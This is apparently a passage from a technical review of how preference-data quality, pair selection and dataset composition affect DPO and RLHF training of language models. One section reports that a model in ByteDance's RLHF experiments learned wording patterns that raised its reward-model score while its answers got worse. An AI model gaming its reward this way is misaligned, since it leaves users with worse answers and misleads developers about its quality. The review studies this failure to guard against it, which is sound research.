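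By the rule for random mistakes, a label that is right 60% of the time is worth 0.04 of a correct label, while one that is right 92% of the time is worth 0.71. Removing a pair instead of flipping its label therefore loses almost nothing if flipped labels are right 60% of the time, and it avoids mixing doubtful labels with good ones, but at 92% it discards a label worth most of a correct one. The PrefCleanBench committee included a later version of one of those two older reward models and several related models, so the accuracy of the committee's flipped labels may have been closer to 60% than to 92%, though nobody has measured this.

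The two studies also trained different kinds of model. One trained a reward model, which can learn from a pair of bad responses as long as the label shows which is worse. Yeh and Li trained a language model that also imitated the chosen responses, so if both responses were poor, it learned to write a poor answer whichever was labeled better, unless the pair was removed.

### Sending the doubtful pairs to people

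Few teams can pay for nine months of annotation, so several groups have looked for the pairs on which a human opinion matters most. *Labels or Preferences?* (2026) treats this as a statistical budgeting problem and derives which examples should get the more expensive kind of label. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) offers a practical procedure, developed mainly at Microsoft.

Xu and colleagues first label every pair with GPT-4o and train a reward model on those labels. They then rank the pairs by margin, which is the reward model's score for the response GPT-4o chose minus its score for the other response. Pairs near the top have large positive margins, and their labels are mostly right. At the very bottom, the margins are so strongly negative that the procedure flips the labels without human review. People check the pairs just above these.

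The next reward model trains on the human-checked pairs and the confident pairs at the top, but skips many of the doubtful ones in between. Each human-checked pair appears several times in the training data so that the far more numerous AI labels don't outweigh it. After a few rounds on a quarter of the dataset, the reward model relabels all of it.

Accuracy on test pairs rose from 74.7% to 89.6% with human labels for 6% of Anthropic-HH, and from 78.8% to 88.0% with human labels for 7% of a dataset of Reddit summaries. The same number of human labels on randomly chosen pairs barely helped. Both Anthropic-HH accuracies are surprisingly high, since Anthropic's researchers agreed with its crowdworkers only about 63% of the time. The test pairs may have been clearer than usual.

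How the labels were used in training mattered as much as the choice of pairs. In a separate experiment on Anthropic-HH, five rounds without human labels raised accuracy from 75.0% to 75.7%. Adding human labels without repeating them or skipping doubtful pairs gave 75.8%, while the full procedure gave 87.7%.

Xu and colleagues then trained language models with DPO on each version of the labels. The table shows win rates against the SFT model, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judge.

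| Labels | Anthropic-HH | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, plus people on random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, plus people on doubtful pairs | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| People only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

The targeted labels did better than a full set of human labels by 2.4 and 2.1 points. Xu and colleagues think this is because human labels contain noise that their reward model partly removed. Gaps this small could be due to chance, but even matching the full set would mean getting the same result with 6 or 7% of the human effort. Relabelling a dataset amounts to flipping many of its labels, so this is some evidence that flipping can help a language model too, if people have guided the model that does the flipping.

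### Removing careless annotators

Developers can also filter by annotator, which helps when labels come from ordinary users who have no reason to be careful. The usual check compares several people's answers to the same pair, but users of a chatbot all ask different questions. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, get around this by taking the two responses from models of different strength. A careful user will pick the stronger model's response more often than not, while a careless one will pick it half the time:

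$$P(\text{picks the stronger model}) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \eta\,\big(\mu - \tfrac{1}{2}\big)$$

Here $\eta$ is the user's attentiveness, from 0 to 1, and $\mu$ is how often a fully attentive user would prefer the stronger model. If $\mu$ is 0.74, a fully attentive user picks the stronger model about 37 times in 50, and a careless user picks it about 25 times.

Cai and Li simulated 400 users with 50 choices each and removed the fifth who seemed least attentive. In four tests with DPO, this raised the win rate over the starting model by 1 to 6 points, despite the smaller dataset. The best share to remove depended on how many users were careless. The method stopped working when both responses came from the same model, because careful and careless users then looked alike.

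The simulated users all shared the preferences of one reward model and differed only in how often they guessed. A real user who paid close attention but liked the weaker model's style would look careless, and the filter would remove their labels. Yeh and Li give a similar warning about automatic cleaning in general.

### Spreading 500 labels over 50,000 pairs

If a group's preferences differ from those that existing models have learned, neither GPT-4o nor a public reward model can be trusted to clean its data. In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, Galatolo and Beloucif (2026) instead start with 500 pairs of responses labelled by the group itself. They record a language model's activations (the numbers in its middle layers) for each response, then train a linear probe, a weighted sum of those numbers, to tell chosen responses from rejected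 ones. They use the probe to label 50,000 new pairs and train the language model on those.

In DPO training on Anthropic-HH, the probe's labels gave better results than the 500 labels alone for four of five models. With the probe's labels, the largest model, which has 14 billion parameters, won 47% of comparisons and lost 29%. The smallest lost slightly more often than it won. However, the probe-labelled set had 100 times as many pairs, so some of its advantage may come from longer training.

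The labels spread by the probe were about as useful as 1,000 to 2,500 original ones. Models trained on them did about as well as models trained on 1,000 original labels, or better, but did worse in every case than models trained on 2,500. The rule for random mistakes predicts a similar number. The probe agreed with the original Anthropic-HH labels about 60% of the time, so under that rule 50,000 of its labels should be about as useful as 2,000 original ones. The match is partly luck, since a probe's mistakes are unlikely to be random.

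Galatolo and Beloucif also compared the probe's labels with all 50,000 original ones. With DPO, models trained on the probe's labels did clearly worse. With IPO, they often did as well or better, and the researchers conclude that IPO tolerates noisy labels well. Their other results cast doubt on this. On UltraFeedback and Nectar, another public dataset, IPO models trained on completely random labels beat those trained on the probe's labels in all ten comparisons. IPO was apparently learning very little from the labels in these runs, so its results are weak evidence of how good the labels were.

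The method has had only limited testing on the groups it is meant for. Galatolo and Beloucif studied PRISM, a dataset of preferences from people in many countries. Activations for chosen and rejected responses differed clearly in models that had only been pretrained, but the difference shrank or disappeared in aligned versions of the same models. A developer serving such a group might therefore do better to fit the probe to a pretrained model. In a first trial on PRISM, models trained on the probe's labels did as well as fully supervised ones in most settings. That trial measured only how closely the models' responses resembled the ones people had chosen, and nobody from those groups judged the results.

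## Which preference pairs teach a model most

Two correctly labeled preference pairs can differ in how much they teach a model. One might compare an excellent answer with a useless one, while the other compares two mediocre answers, one slightly better. Researchers disagree about which kind is more useful, and much of the disagreement comes from assuming that a pair is equally useful for every model.

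### The quality of the chosen response

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, argue that the chosen response matters most. They derive the model that DPO would reach with unlimited data and training, assuming that the chosen and rejected responses to a prompt are independent of each other:

$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

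Here $\pi_w$ is how often response $y$ appears as the chosen response to prompt $x$, and $\pi_l$ is how often it appears as the rejected one. If $\beta$ is 1 and the rejected responses come from the starting model, $\pi_l$ and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ cancel, and the trained model reproduces the chosen responses. Pan and colleagues conclude that the chosen responses limit how good the model can get, and that the rejected ones matter less as long as they differ enough from the chosen ones to give a signal.

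They also consider online training in which the chosen responses stay fixed and the current model writes the rejected ones. They show that when $\beta$ is small, this form of DPO is almost equivalent to SFT on the chosen responses with a small KL penalty. The two methods also performed similarly in their experiment on UltraFeedback prompts. SFT scored 35.8 on AlpacaEval 2 and this form of DPO scored 37.6, and the two differed by less than a point on four other benchmarks.

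For their main test, Pan et al. trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open 8-billion-parameter model, on 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts with five responses each. A Skywork reward model ranked each prompt's responses. The table shows average scores over three runs.

| Chosen / rejected | AlpacaEval 2 | TruthfulQA | MMLU (knowledge) | IFEval | School maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 12.7 | 46.8 | 62.1 | 74.3 | 76.8 |
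| Low / worst | 25.8 | 56.1 | 61.4 | 76.5 | 79.3 |
| Medium / worst | 26.7 | 58.0 | 62.1 | 75.8 | 78.6 |
| High / worst | 30.9 | 61.3 | 63.7 | 77.0 | 79.5 |
| Best / worst | 36.5 | 62.2 | 64.8 | 77.4 | 80.4 |
| Best / low | 34.5 | 58.6 | 63.4 | 76.9 | 80.8 |
| Best / medium | 34.2 | 59.4 | 63.3 | 76.7 | 80.2 |
| Best / high | 33.6 | 58.7 | 62.5 | 76.0 | 79.0 |

On AlpacaEval, improving the chosen response from low to best added 10.7 points, while worsening the rejected response from high to worst added 2.9. But on IFEval and school maths, the rejected response made slightly more difference than the chosen one. The evidence that the chosen response matters more therefore comes mostly from AlpacaEval, where an LLM judges the answers.

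Improving the chosen response also widens the gap between the two, so Pan et al. ran another test in which they kept the chosen responses and swapped the rejected ones. Widening the average gap from 1.9 to 3.5 on the reward model's scale added 1.4 points on AlpacaEval, and widening it from 1.3 to 4.5 in a second comparison added 0.8. Raising the average score of the chosen responses by 2.2, with the gap held at about 3.5, added much more, at 8.7 points. This is good evidence that very wide gaps aren't needed. It is little help in judging near-ties, because even at a gap of 1.3 the reward model predicts that people will prefer the chosen response 79% of the time.

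### Learning from two weak responses

In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) argue that a model can learn from responses no better than its own, provided that one response in each pair is reliably better than the other. They call this difference in quality the delta.

Their simplest experiment uses the number of bold section headings as a stand-in for quality. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model wrote 5.9 headings per answer on average. SFT on answers with three headings reduced this to 4.4. DPO on pairs that preferred three headings to two raised it to 81.1 and made almost every word a heading. Reversing the pairs reduced it to 1.1, and pairs with equal numbers of headings left it at about 6. The pairs taught the model a direction but not where to stop, so it continued far beyond the examples, which is useful only when the direction is right.

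Geng and colleagues then tried real preference data, starting from the same Tülu model that Pan and colleagues used. Tülu's developers had built a preference dataset from 271,000 prompts, using responses from much larger models and about $10,000 worth of GPT-4o judgments. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts but used no judge. They took every chosen response from the 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 and every rejected one from the 1.5-billion-parameter version. Training on these pairs raised Tülu's average on 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4, while training on the original dataset raised it to 63.0. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model itself averaged only 57.5.

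Despite that average, Qwen 3B was better than Tülu on seven of the 11 benchmarks, and solved twice as many competition maths problems. Tülu gained an average of 8.1 points on those seven and 2.6 on the four where Qwen was weaker. Good chosen responses clearly helped, but Tülu also improved where the model that wrote them was weaker than Tülu itself. When the chosen responses came from Qwen 1.5B, which solves 66.2% of school maths problems, Tülu's score on those problems rose from 76.0% to 79.8%.

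To explain this, Geng and colleagues analyse a simple classifier that learns to prefer one teacher's answers to a worse teacher's. Let $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ measure how closely the student, the better teacher and the worse teacher match the correct rule, with 1 for a perfect match. With enough parameters and a suitable amount of training, the student very probably improves if

$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) - \alpha_0 s > 0$$

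where $s$ measures how much the difference between the teachers would reinforce the student's existing errors. Suppose the student is right 80% of the time and the teachers 60% and 53%, which correspond to values of about 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1. The first term is 0.2 × 0.36 = 0.072, so training helps unless $s$ is above 0.09. In a model with many parameters, unrelated errors seldom overlap that much. The first term also shrinks as the student gets better, so the same two teachers have less to offer a stronger student.

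### Whether the two findings conflict

Pan and colleagues' formula allows a model to become much better than its chosen responses, though they think this is unreasonable to expect. Suppose 50% of a model's answers are good, compared with 40% of the chosen responses and 20% of the rejected ones. With $\beta$ at 1, the formula multiplies the share of good answers by 40/20 = 2 and the share of poor ones by 60/80 = 0.75. After rescaling, 73% of the trained model's answers are good, even though both the chosen and the rejected responses were worse than the original model's answers.

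Pan et al. also prove that DPO can't make a response more likely if it never appears in the data. The proof treats each response separately, but a real language model uses the same parameters for all of them, so training on some responses changes how likely others are. None of the answers in the headings experiment had 81 headings.

Their table contains a possible case of delta learning. Training the model to prefer the second-worst responses to the worst ones doubled its AlpacaEval score and raised three of the other four scores. However, the low-ranked responses may still have been better than Tülu's own.

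Studies disagree about whether improving the chosen responses keeps helping. Geng and colleagues built 21 datasets from every pairing of seven Qwen models and had GPT-4o rate samples of the responses from 1 to 5. Results improved as the delta between chosen and rejected responses grew to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. Once the chosen responses were as good as the model's own, improving them further added little. But in Pan and colleagues' experiment, moving from high-quality chosen responses to the best ones still added 5.6 points on AlpacaEval.

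The benchmarks explain part of this. On Pan and colleagues' other four tests, the same step added only 0.4 to 1.1 points, and AlpacaEval is one of 11 benchmarks in Geng and colleagues' average. The amount of data may explain more. Training on the Qwen 3B pairs brought Tülu to 36.1 on AlpacaEval, almost level with the best result in Pan and colleagues' table, but used over six times as many prompts. Excellent chosen responses may bring a model to similar performance with fewer pairs. A developer who can't get them can still improve a model with weaker ones, as long as they are clearly better than the rejected responses and not far below the model's own level.

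These results apply to DPO. Similar Qwen pairs produced a poor reward model when Melikidze and colleagues tried them.

### Large gaps or small ones

Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, prefer pairs with large differences. They point out that a label records which response won, but not how clearly. If people would choose the winner with probability $p$, and the reward model's margin is $m$, treating the label as certain changes the loss on that pair by

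$$(1-p)\,m$$

Lin and colleagues average the squares of the two factors separately, and conclude that the error is smallest when $p$ is high and similar across the dataset. But the factors aren't independent, because a near-tie has a $p$ near 50% and a margin near zero. If $p$ follows from the margin through the Bradley–Terry formula, the error is 0.09 at a margin of 0.2, peaks at 0.28 around 1.3, and falls to 0.14 at 3. The argument therefore doesn't justify discarding near-ties, and preferring large gaps needs support from experiments.

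In experiments by Lin et al., filtering preference pairs by reward margin improved RLHF results. They trained a reward model on Anthropic-HH, ranked the pairs by margin, and trained a new reward model on the pairs with the largest margins. They then used the new reward model for RLHF and had GPT-4 compare the resulting responses with the chosen responses in the test set. For three models of 3 to 7 billion parameters, the win rate rose from 64.8% to 69.9%, from 80.1% to 89.8%, and from 64.3% to 75.0%. These are the best results from several filter settings, which kept 40 to 60% of the data, so they are somewhat optimistic. Stricter filtering often made results worse, which Lin et al. attribute to the reward model learning an overly simple version of human preferences.

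Much of the filter's gain probably came from removing doubtful labels. When GPT-4 judged 512 of the pairs 12 times each, it agreed with the human label 83% of the time in the fifth of pairs with the largest margins, but less than half the time in the fifth with the smallest. This strongly supports filtering Anthropic-HH, but gives little reason to prefer large-margin pairs in a dataset whose labels are already correct.

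Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis*, recommend the opposite, good responses that are close together. They reason that an obvious preference teaches little. For each prompt, they calculate the average score of the responses and the variance. They set aside the third of the prompts with the highest variance and split the rest by average score. Here are win rates on AlpacaEval after training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on parts of UltraFeedback:

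| Training data | SimPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Full dataset | 17.5% | 18.2% |
| Random third | 4.9% | 13.5% |
| Widely spread scores | 4.2% | 8.6% |
| Similar scores, low average | 5.2% | 11.6% |
| Similar scores, high average | 25.2% | 17.7% |

Similar scores helped only when their average was high. When it was low, they were hardly better than widely spread scores under SimPO, and worse than random choice under DPO. Lee and colleagues didn't split the widely spread group by quality, so they never tested excellent chosen responses against clearly worse ones. Their results support high quality, in line with Pan and colleagues, more than small gaps. With Mistral-7B and DPO, the recommended third of the data did no better than a random third on this benchmark.

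Other researchers have had most success with moderate gaps, as He and colleagues did in *AIR*. In *Beyond Under-Alignment*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model to write accurate biographies, using pairs in which one biography had a higher share of correct facts. They compared equal-sized groups of pairs with gaps of up to 10 percentage points, 10 to 20, and over 20. Training on the middle group gave the best results on questions unlike the training prompts. Pan and colleagues also cite two studies that found moderate gaps best, which would be a reason not to automatically use the lowest-scored response as the rejected one.

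### One question, five answers

Suppose someone asks how to stop a door from squeaking, and a judge scores five answers out of 10. Answer A explains clearly how to oil the hinges (9). B gives the same advice at greater length (8). C says "try some oil" without mentioning the hinges (6), which is typical of the model in training. D recommends a new door (4), and E explains how to paint one (1). The rules would choose differently:

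| What the rule looks for | Pair | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Best chosen response (Pan and colleagues) | A over C, D or E | A has the highest score, and the choice of rejected response matters less |
| Clear delta (Geng and colleagues) | C over E is enough | C matches the model's level and is clearly better than E |
| Largest difference (Lin and colleagues) | A over E | the gap is 8 points |
| Good and close (Lee and colleagues) | A over B | the average is 8.5 and the gap only 1 |
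| Moderate difference (Yuan and colleagues) | A over D | the gap is 5 points, and the rejected answer is at least about squeaking |

Lee and colleagues apply their rule to whole prompts, but when each prompt has only two responses, ranking pairs by variance gives the same order as ranking them by the gap.

These pairs also teach different things. A over E teaches the model to stay on the subject, A over D to suggest the cheaper remedy, and A over B to be brief. A model that never strays from the subject learns almost nothing from A over E, however wide the gap between the two answers. Scores from an outside judge can't show this because they rate only the answers.

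### Measuring the effect of a single pair

In *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) try to measure how each preference pair affects a particular model. The direct method is to train the model on all the pairs, retrain it without one of them, and compare the results on a separate validation set. Doing this for each of 5,000 pairs would take 5,001 training runs.

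An influence function estimates the same effect from gradients, which show how each parameter affects a loss:

$$I(d) = \nabla L_{\mathrm{val}}(\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell(\theta; d) \approx \nabla L_{\mathrm{val}}(\theta)^{\top}\, \nabla \ell(\theta; d)$$

Here $\ell(\theta; d)$ is the loss on pair $d$, $L_{\mathrm{val}}$ is the average loss on the validation set, and $H$ describes the curvature of the training loss near the current parameters $\theta$. Computing $H$ for a language model takes too much computation, so Zhang and colleagues drop it, as others have done. The remaining expression is positive if learning from the pair would also lower the validation loss, and negative if it would raise that loss.

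The same preference pair can help one model and harm another. Suppose a pair pushes a model toward shorter answers (+1) but slightly less accurate ones (−0.3). A long-winded model would do better on the validation set with much shorter answers (+0.8) and slightly more accuracy (+0.2), so the pair's influence is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.74. A model that is already too brief would do better with longer answers (−0.3) and more accuracy (+0.8), so the same pair's influence is −0.3 × 1 − 0.8 × 0.3 = −0.54.

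Selecting the pairs with the highest influence didn't work well. Zhang et al. trained two models of about 0.6 and 1 billion parameters on 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs, divided the pairs into thirds by influence, and continued training on each third. The middle third steadily improved the models' ability to tell chosen from rejected responses in new pairs, while the lowest third made it worse.

With the highest third, the average margin on new pairs kept rising, but eventually the loss rose too. This can happen when a few margins grow very large while many others shrink. If two pairs both have a margin of 1, their average loss is 0.31. If the margins change to 6 and −1, the average margin rises to 2.5, but the average loss rises to 0.66 and the model now gets one pair wrong. Zhang and colleagues think the pairs in the highest third fit the quirks of the validation set too closely. Their truncated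 influence function therefore keeps only pairs whose influence is between a lower and an upper limit.

Even this takes about 10 hours for 5,000 pairs and a 1-billion-parameter model, so they developed a substitute that takes five minutes. It selects pairs that fall in the middle range on two measures, the model's implicit margin and the difference between the model's loss on the pair and the loss of a copy trained on the validation set. The selected sets shared 70 to 78% of their pairs with the full method's sets. This overlap may be less impressive than it sounds, because random selection would give about 64% if each set contained 64% of the data, as in several of the main experiments.

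The selected pairs nevertheless produced a better model than the full set. Zhang et al. trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO on the selected 64% of their UltraFeedback training pairs. Its win rate over the SFT model on AlpacaEval was 87.1%, compared with 78.4% when trained on all the pairs and 83.8% when trained on the same number of pairs selected by an outside reward model. Training only on the discarded pairs gave 61.2%, so those pairs were much less useful but still improved the model.

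The evidence that a preference pair's value depends on the model being trained is suggestive but not conclusive. The sets selected for different models overlapped more within a model family than between families, but this shows only that the method chose different pairs for different models. Zhang and colleagues' comparison with GPT-4 filtering is more direct, because GPT-4's scores don't depend on which model is being trained. On Vicuna-Bench, a set of 80 questions, keeping the 64% of pairs that GPT-4 favoured raised Llama's win rate from 73.8% to 80.3% but lowered the win rate of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 from 62.1% to 52.2%. With so few questions, much of these changes could be due to chance. On AlpacaEval, the filter added 2.7 points for Llama and made no difference to Qwen. Training each model on the pairs selected for the other would be a stronger test.

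### Pairs that are too hard

*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) proposes selecting hard pairs, those with small implicit reward margins, because they produce larger updates than easy pairs. In the door example, C over D might be such a pair, if the model assigns the two responses similar implicit rewards.

*Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) reports that including the most difficult pairs lowered win rate by 9.4% in experiments with four SFT models on UltraFeedback. It calls a pair difficult if its validation loss is high, meaning that the model does badly on the pair when it isn't in the training data.

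Wrong labels could explain some of this harm, since a mislabelled pair also has a high loss. But they probably don't explain a result from Geng and colleagues. Only two of their 21 datasets made Tülu worse, and both preferred responses from the 72-billion-parameter Qwen to those from the 32- or 14-billion-parameter version. During training, both the chosen and the rejected responses became less likely. They suggest that both were much better than what Tülu usually wrote, so training it to avoid the rejected response also made it less likely to give good answers.

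Yuan and colleagues measured difficulty by prompting the model many times to judge whether a fact was true. They made pairs only from facts of medium difficulty, which the model sometimes got right and sometimes wrong. Adding about 2,000 such pairs to the biographies raised average accuracy after DPO from 62.8% to 65.1% for one Llama model and from 72.6% to 76.2% for a newer one. The newer model had scored 78.2% before any of this training, so the extra pairs recovered only part of the lost accuracy. Yuan and colleagues didn't compare these pairs with pairs built from facts that the model always or never got right, so the benefit of medium difficulty is still an assumption here.

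Deng and colleagues' BeeS selects pairs with large implicit margins, the difficulty-based method selects pairs with small ones, and Zhang and colleagues select pairs in the middle. All three groups report gains, partly because they measure margins at different stages of training and with different models. BeeS also requires agreement from an outside reward model, which could remove many pairs that a model separates easily for the wrong reasons.

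### Why one quality score isn't enough

The noise rate of a dataset's labels and the average reward of its responses cannot show how much a particular model will learn from it. Geng and colleagues filtered UltraFeedback to leave only responses from models weaker than two Llama models, then trained both Llama models on the filtered data with DPO. The average score on eight benchmarks rose by 1.2 points for the 3-billion-parameter model and 0.6 for the 8-billion-parameter one. When they instead used the chosen responses for SFT, the averages fell by 3.8 and 7.8 points, respectively. On these benchmarks, the size of both effects depended on how good the model already was.

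A fixed dataset can therefore lose value as models improve, even if every label stays correct. Chosen responses that were once better than a model's own may now be worse, and contrasts that once taught it something may become obvious. Labels are expensive and worth keeping, but a developer who moves to a stronger model should select from them again. At the speed Zhang and colleagues report for their 1-billion-parameter model, scoring 60,000 pairs would take about an hour on one GPU, plus the time to train the copy on the validation set.

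## How prompts, sources and annotators change the result

A dataset of only correct, informative pairs can still train a model badly if the pairs cover the wrong tasks or reflect too few people. For example, each of the roughly 55,000 pairs in the public dataset Code-Preference-Pairs compares working code with a copy that contains deliberate bugs, so the labels are unusually reliable. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues used it to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO (*When Data Is the Algorithm*, 2025). The model's score on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, rose from 57.9 to 70.7, but its score on a set of school science questions fell from 55.0 to 45.1. Its average over 14 benchmarks hardly changed. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model gained about as much on code and lost nothing on science, so the dataset doesn't always cause this loss.

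The source of preference pairs can also matter more than their number. For example, reward models trained on StackExchange votes were better than those trained on votes from Reddit or Quora.

### Five public datasets and a mixture

Djuhera and colleagues trained both models on five public datasets, using the same settings and one pass over each. They then built a sixth dataset, UltraMix, from those five.

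| Training data | Pairs | Most common tasks | Llama average | Qwen average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | | | 50.1 | 56.6 |
| TuluDPO | 273,000 | information 38%, maths 17% | 54.0 | 59.6 |
| ORPO | 44,000 | information 38%, maths 29% | 52.1 | 58.5 |
| UltraFeedback | about 60,000 | information 49%, code 13% | 51.4 | 58.4 |
| HelpSteer2 | 11,000 | information 51%, creative writing 9% | 50.4 | 57.0 |
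| Code-Preference-Pairs | 55,000 | code 100% | 50.2 | 58.1 |
| UltraMix | 190,000 | information 33%, code 21% | 56.0 | 62.1 |

The largest dataset did best of the original five, but size doesn't explain the rest of the order. ORPO is smaller than UltraFeedback but did slightly better, perhaps because its share of maths is eight times as large. ORPO also beat TuluDPO on school maths problems with both models, although TuluDPO contains over three times as many maths pairs. TuluDPO did better on harder competition problems.

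Djuhera and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to label the task, difficulty and clarity of each prompt in the datasets, and a reward model to score both responses. In the four general datasets, the reward model gave the higher score to the response labeled as preferred in only 70 to 80% of pairs.

UltraMix was built from pairs with clear prompts that were harder than "very easy" and chosen responses that the reward model also preferred. Pairs were dropped if the chosen response scored in the bottom quarter of its source dataset (the bottom four-fifths for Code-Preference-Pairs), and duplicate prompts were removed. Training on the remaining 170,000 pairs gave slightly better results on average than training on TuluDPO, but worse results on code and on following precise instructions, so 17,000 maths and code pairs were added back. A further 3,000 information and reasoning pairs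 were then added back, which had high-scoring responses but only average prompts.

The resulting dataset is 30% smaller than TuluDPO and outperformed it on all eight models tested, by 1.1 to 2.5 points. Too much training probably doesn't explain TuluDPO's lower scores, since it had outperformed four smaller datasets despite requiring the most updates.

It is less clear that the mix of tasks explains UltraMix's improvement. The last step, which added a net 3,000 pairs, apparently raised the eight averages by 0.2 to 0.7 points, a lot for under 2% of the data. But UltraMix's breakdown by source implies that this step removed about 9,000 UltraFeedback pairs and added about 12,000 from TuluDPO, perhaps because the two datasets share many prompts and only one version of each prompt could stay. Djuhera and colleagues credit the larger share of information-seeking questions. One of their tables shows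 that share rising from 28.5% to 38.7% between the first version and the last, but another shows it rising only from 31.4% to 32.7%.

Most of UltraMix (81%) comes from a single dataset, TuluDPO. Just removing the TuluDPO pairs whose labels contradicted the reward model's ranking raised the average by almost a point for both models, which is between a third and a half of UltraMix's lead.

### Which attributes predicted performance

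The most consistent predictor was whether the reward model scored the preferred response above the rejected one. Removing the pairs where it did not improved results by 0.5 to 1.5 points across all five datasets and both models. The size of the gap between the scores was a poor predictor. On HelpSteer3, a newer set of human comparisons, keeping only the 40% of pairs with the widest gaps lowered the averages by 1.1 and 0.7 points, while removing only the misordered pairs raised them by 0.7 and 0.4. Filtering by gap size also left less data to train on, which may explain some of the loss.

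No single filter was enough when Djuhera and colleagues built a mixture. For Llama, filtering only by label order gave an average of 51.7 and filtering only by prompt quality gave 53.3, both below TuluDPO's 54.0. These results are hard to reconcile with the gains on the separate datasets. The mixture's different balance of tasks doesn't obviously explain them, because the mixture drew on a whole dataset of code and still scored 8 points below TuluDPO on HumanEval.

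The recipe leaves out language and safety because an earlier study of SFT data by the same team found no significant link between either one and performance. The team didn't test this again for preference data. Four of the datasets are 96 to 99% English, TuluDPO is about 88% English, and the benchmarks are in English, so the comparison can't show how leaving out a language affects the people who speak it.

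### Choosing prompts for reinforcement learning

The composition of the data also matters in reinforcement learning, where a developer can easily collect millions of prompts. In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, researchers at ByteDance added five million new prompts to an original one million. A model with about 25 billion parameters scored 37.7 both with and without the extra prompts. During the larger run, scores peaked after about 3,500 steps and then declined.

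The researchers traced the problem to the prompts on which the model seemed to do best. Their reward model compared each response with a reference, which was a known answer for reasoning tasks and the best of several SFT responses for other tasks. A score of 0.5 meant the two were equally good. Responses to about 90% of the new prompts scored above 0.5, but the researchers read the high-scoring responses and found that many were worse than the reference. The model had learned patterns of wording that raised its score, and the worst cases were among the highest-scoring responses.

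Pre-PPO, a method for selecting prompts, keeps the tenth of the new prompts with the lowest scores, after adjusting for differences between subjects. It was combined with a schedule that starts with code, then adds maths and finally everything else. Together they raised the score of a model with about 150 billion parameters on a harder test set from 34.0 to 35.4, and prompt selection alone accounted for 1.1 of those 1.4 points. In a human evaluation, the overall score rose from 64.4 to 67.6, but of the five skills covered, only science and maths improved by a statistically significant amount.

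The schedule made sense because some rewards were harder to exploit than others. Scores rose throughout training on tasks that a program checked. They rose until about step 2,800 on tasks where the reward model had a known answer, and until about step 2,100 on the rest. So the mix of prompts partly determines how long a developer can train before over-optimization begins.

The responses also became more alike as training went on, which limits further progress because reinforcement learning depends on differences between responses. The ByteDance team sampled five responses to each prompt and counted the edits needed to turn one into another. On tasks with no known answer, such as creative writing, the reward model gave clearly different scores only to responses that differed a lot. With known answers or automatic checks, it could also distinguish nearly identical responses. The team suspects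 that learning large, obvious differences early makes it harder to learn subtle ones later. With the new method, creative responses stayed more varied than in the baseline, while responses to maths and coding prompts became less varied, which probably matters less when there is one right answer.

### Safety pairs from one model or several

Many preference datasets draw responses from several models to get variety. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *More is Less* that this backfires in safety training. They trained each of six models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using DPO on 10,000 prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, and changed only where the responses came from. They sent each model 100 harmful requests. GPT-4o rated the replies from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and a 5 counted as a successful attack. A cruder measure counted an attack as successful if the reply contained no phrase from a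 list of refusals. The table shows the average attack success rates over the six models.

| Chosen response | Rejected response | GPT-4o's verdict | No refusal phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| model's own best | model's own worst | 14% | 54% |
| best from 11 models | worst from 11 models | 22% | 36% |
| original dataset's | original dataset's | 26% | 74% |
| best from 6 models | worst from 6 models | 28% | 63% |
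| GPT-4o's | model's own | 54% | 77% |
| a larger model's | model's own | 55% | 85% |
| original dataset's | model's own | 57% | 86% |

Each model was safest after training on its own responses, as judged by GPT-4o. On the other measure, training on responses from the pool of 11 models gave better results for five of the six models and tied for the sixth. GPT-4o's judgments are probably the better guide, since a reply can be harmless without containing a refusal. But each rate is based on 100 requests, and for three of the six models, GPT-4o's judgments put self-training only 2 or 3 points ahead of the 11-model pool.

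The evidence against pairing another source's response with the model's own is much stronger. Wang and colleagues think the two responses in such a pair are too easy to tell apart. When GPT-4o wrote the chosen responses, the training loss fell almost to zero within a few steps, and a simple classifier could separate chosen from rejected responses nearly perfectly. The model could lower the loss by imitating GPT-4o's style without learning what to refuse. *AIR* reports a similar collapse when every chosen response came from other models.

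Nobody has identified the feature that makes the pairs recognizable. Wang and colleagues tested three changes to the two responses. The success rate for one model moved from 51% to 49% when they matched the responses for length, 60% when they removed stray formatting, and 53% when they matched the responses for relevance to the prompt.

Wrong labels could also explain part of the result. In the last row of the table, only the rejected responses differ from the original dataset, yet attacks succeeded more than twice as often. All six models had already been through SFT on safety data, so some of their own responses may have been safer than the "chosen" ones, but nobody checked. The three best arrangements for building new pairs all used a reward model to pick both responses. A developer can therefore mix sources with less risk if something other than the source determines which response is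 preferred.

The choice of source hardly affected general ability. In a parallel test with UltraFeedback prompts, each model's average over five benchmarks varied by no more than two points, so a developer who looked only at those benchmarks would have missed the safety problem.

### More safety data in Hausa

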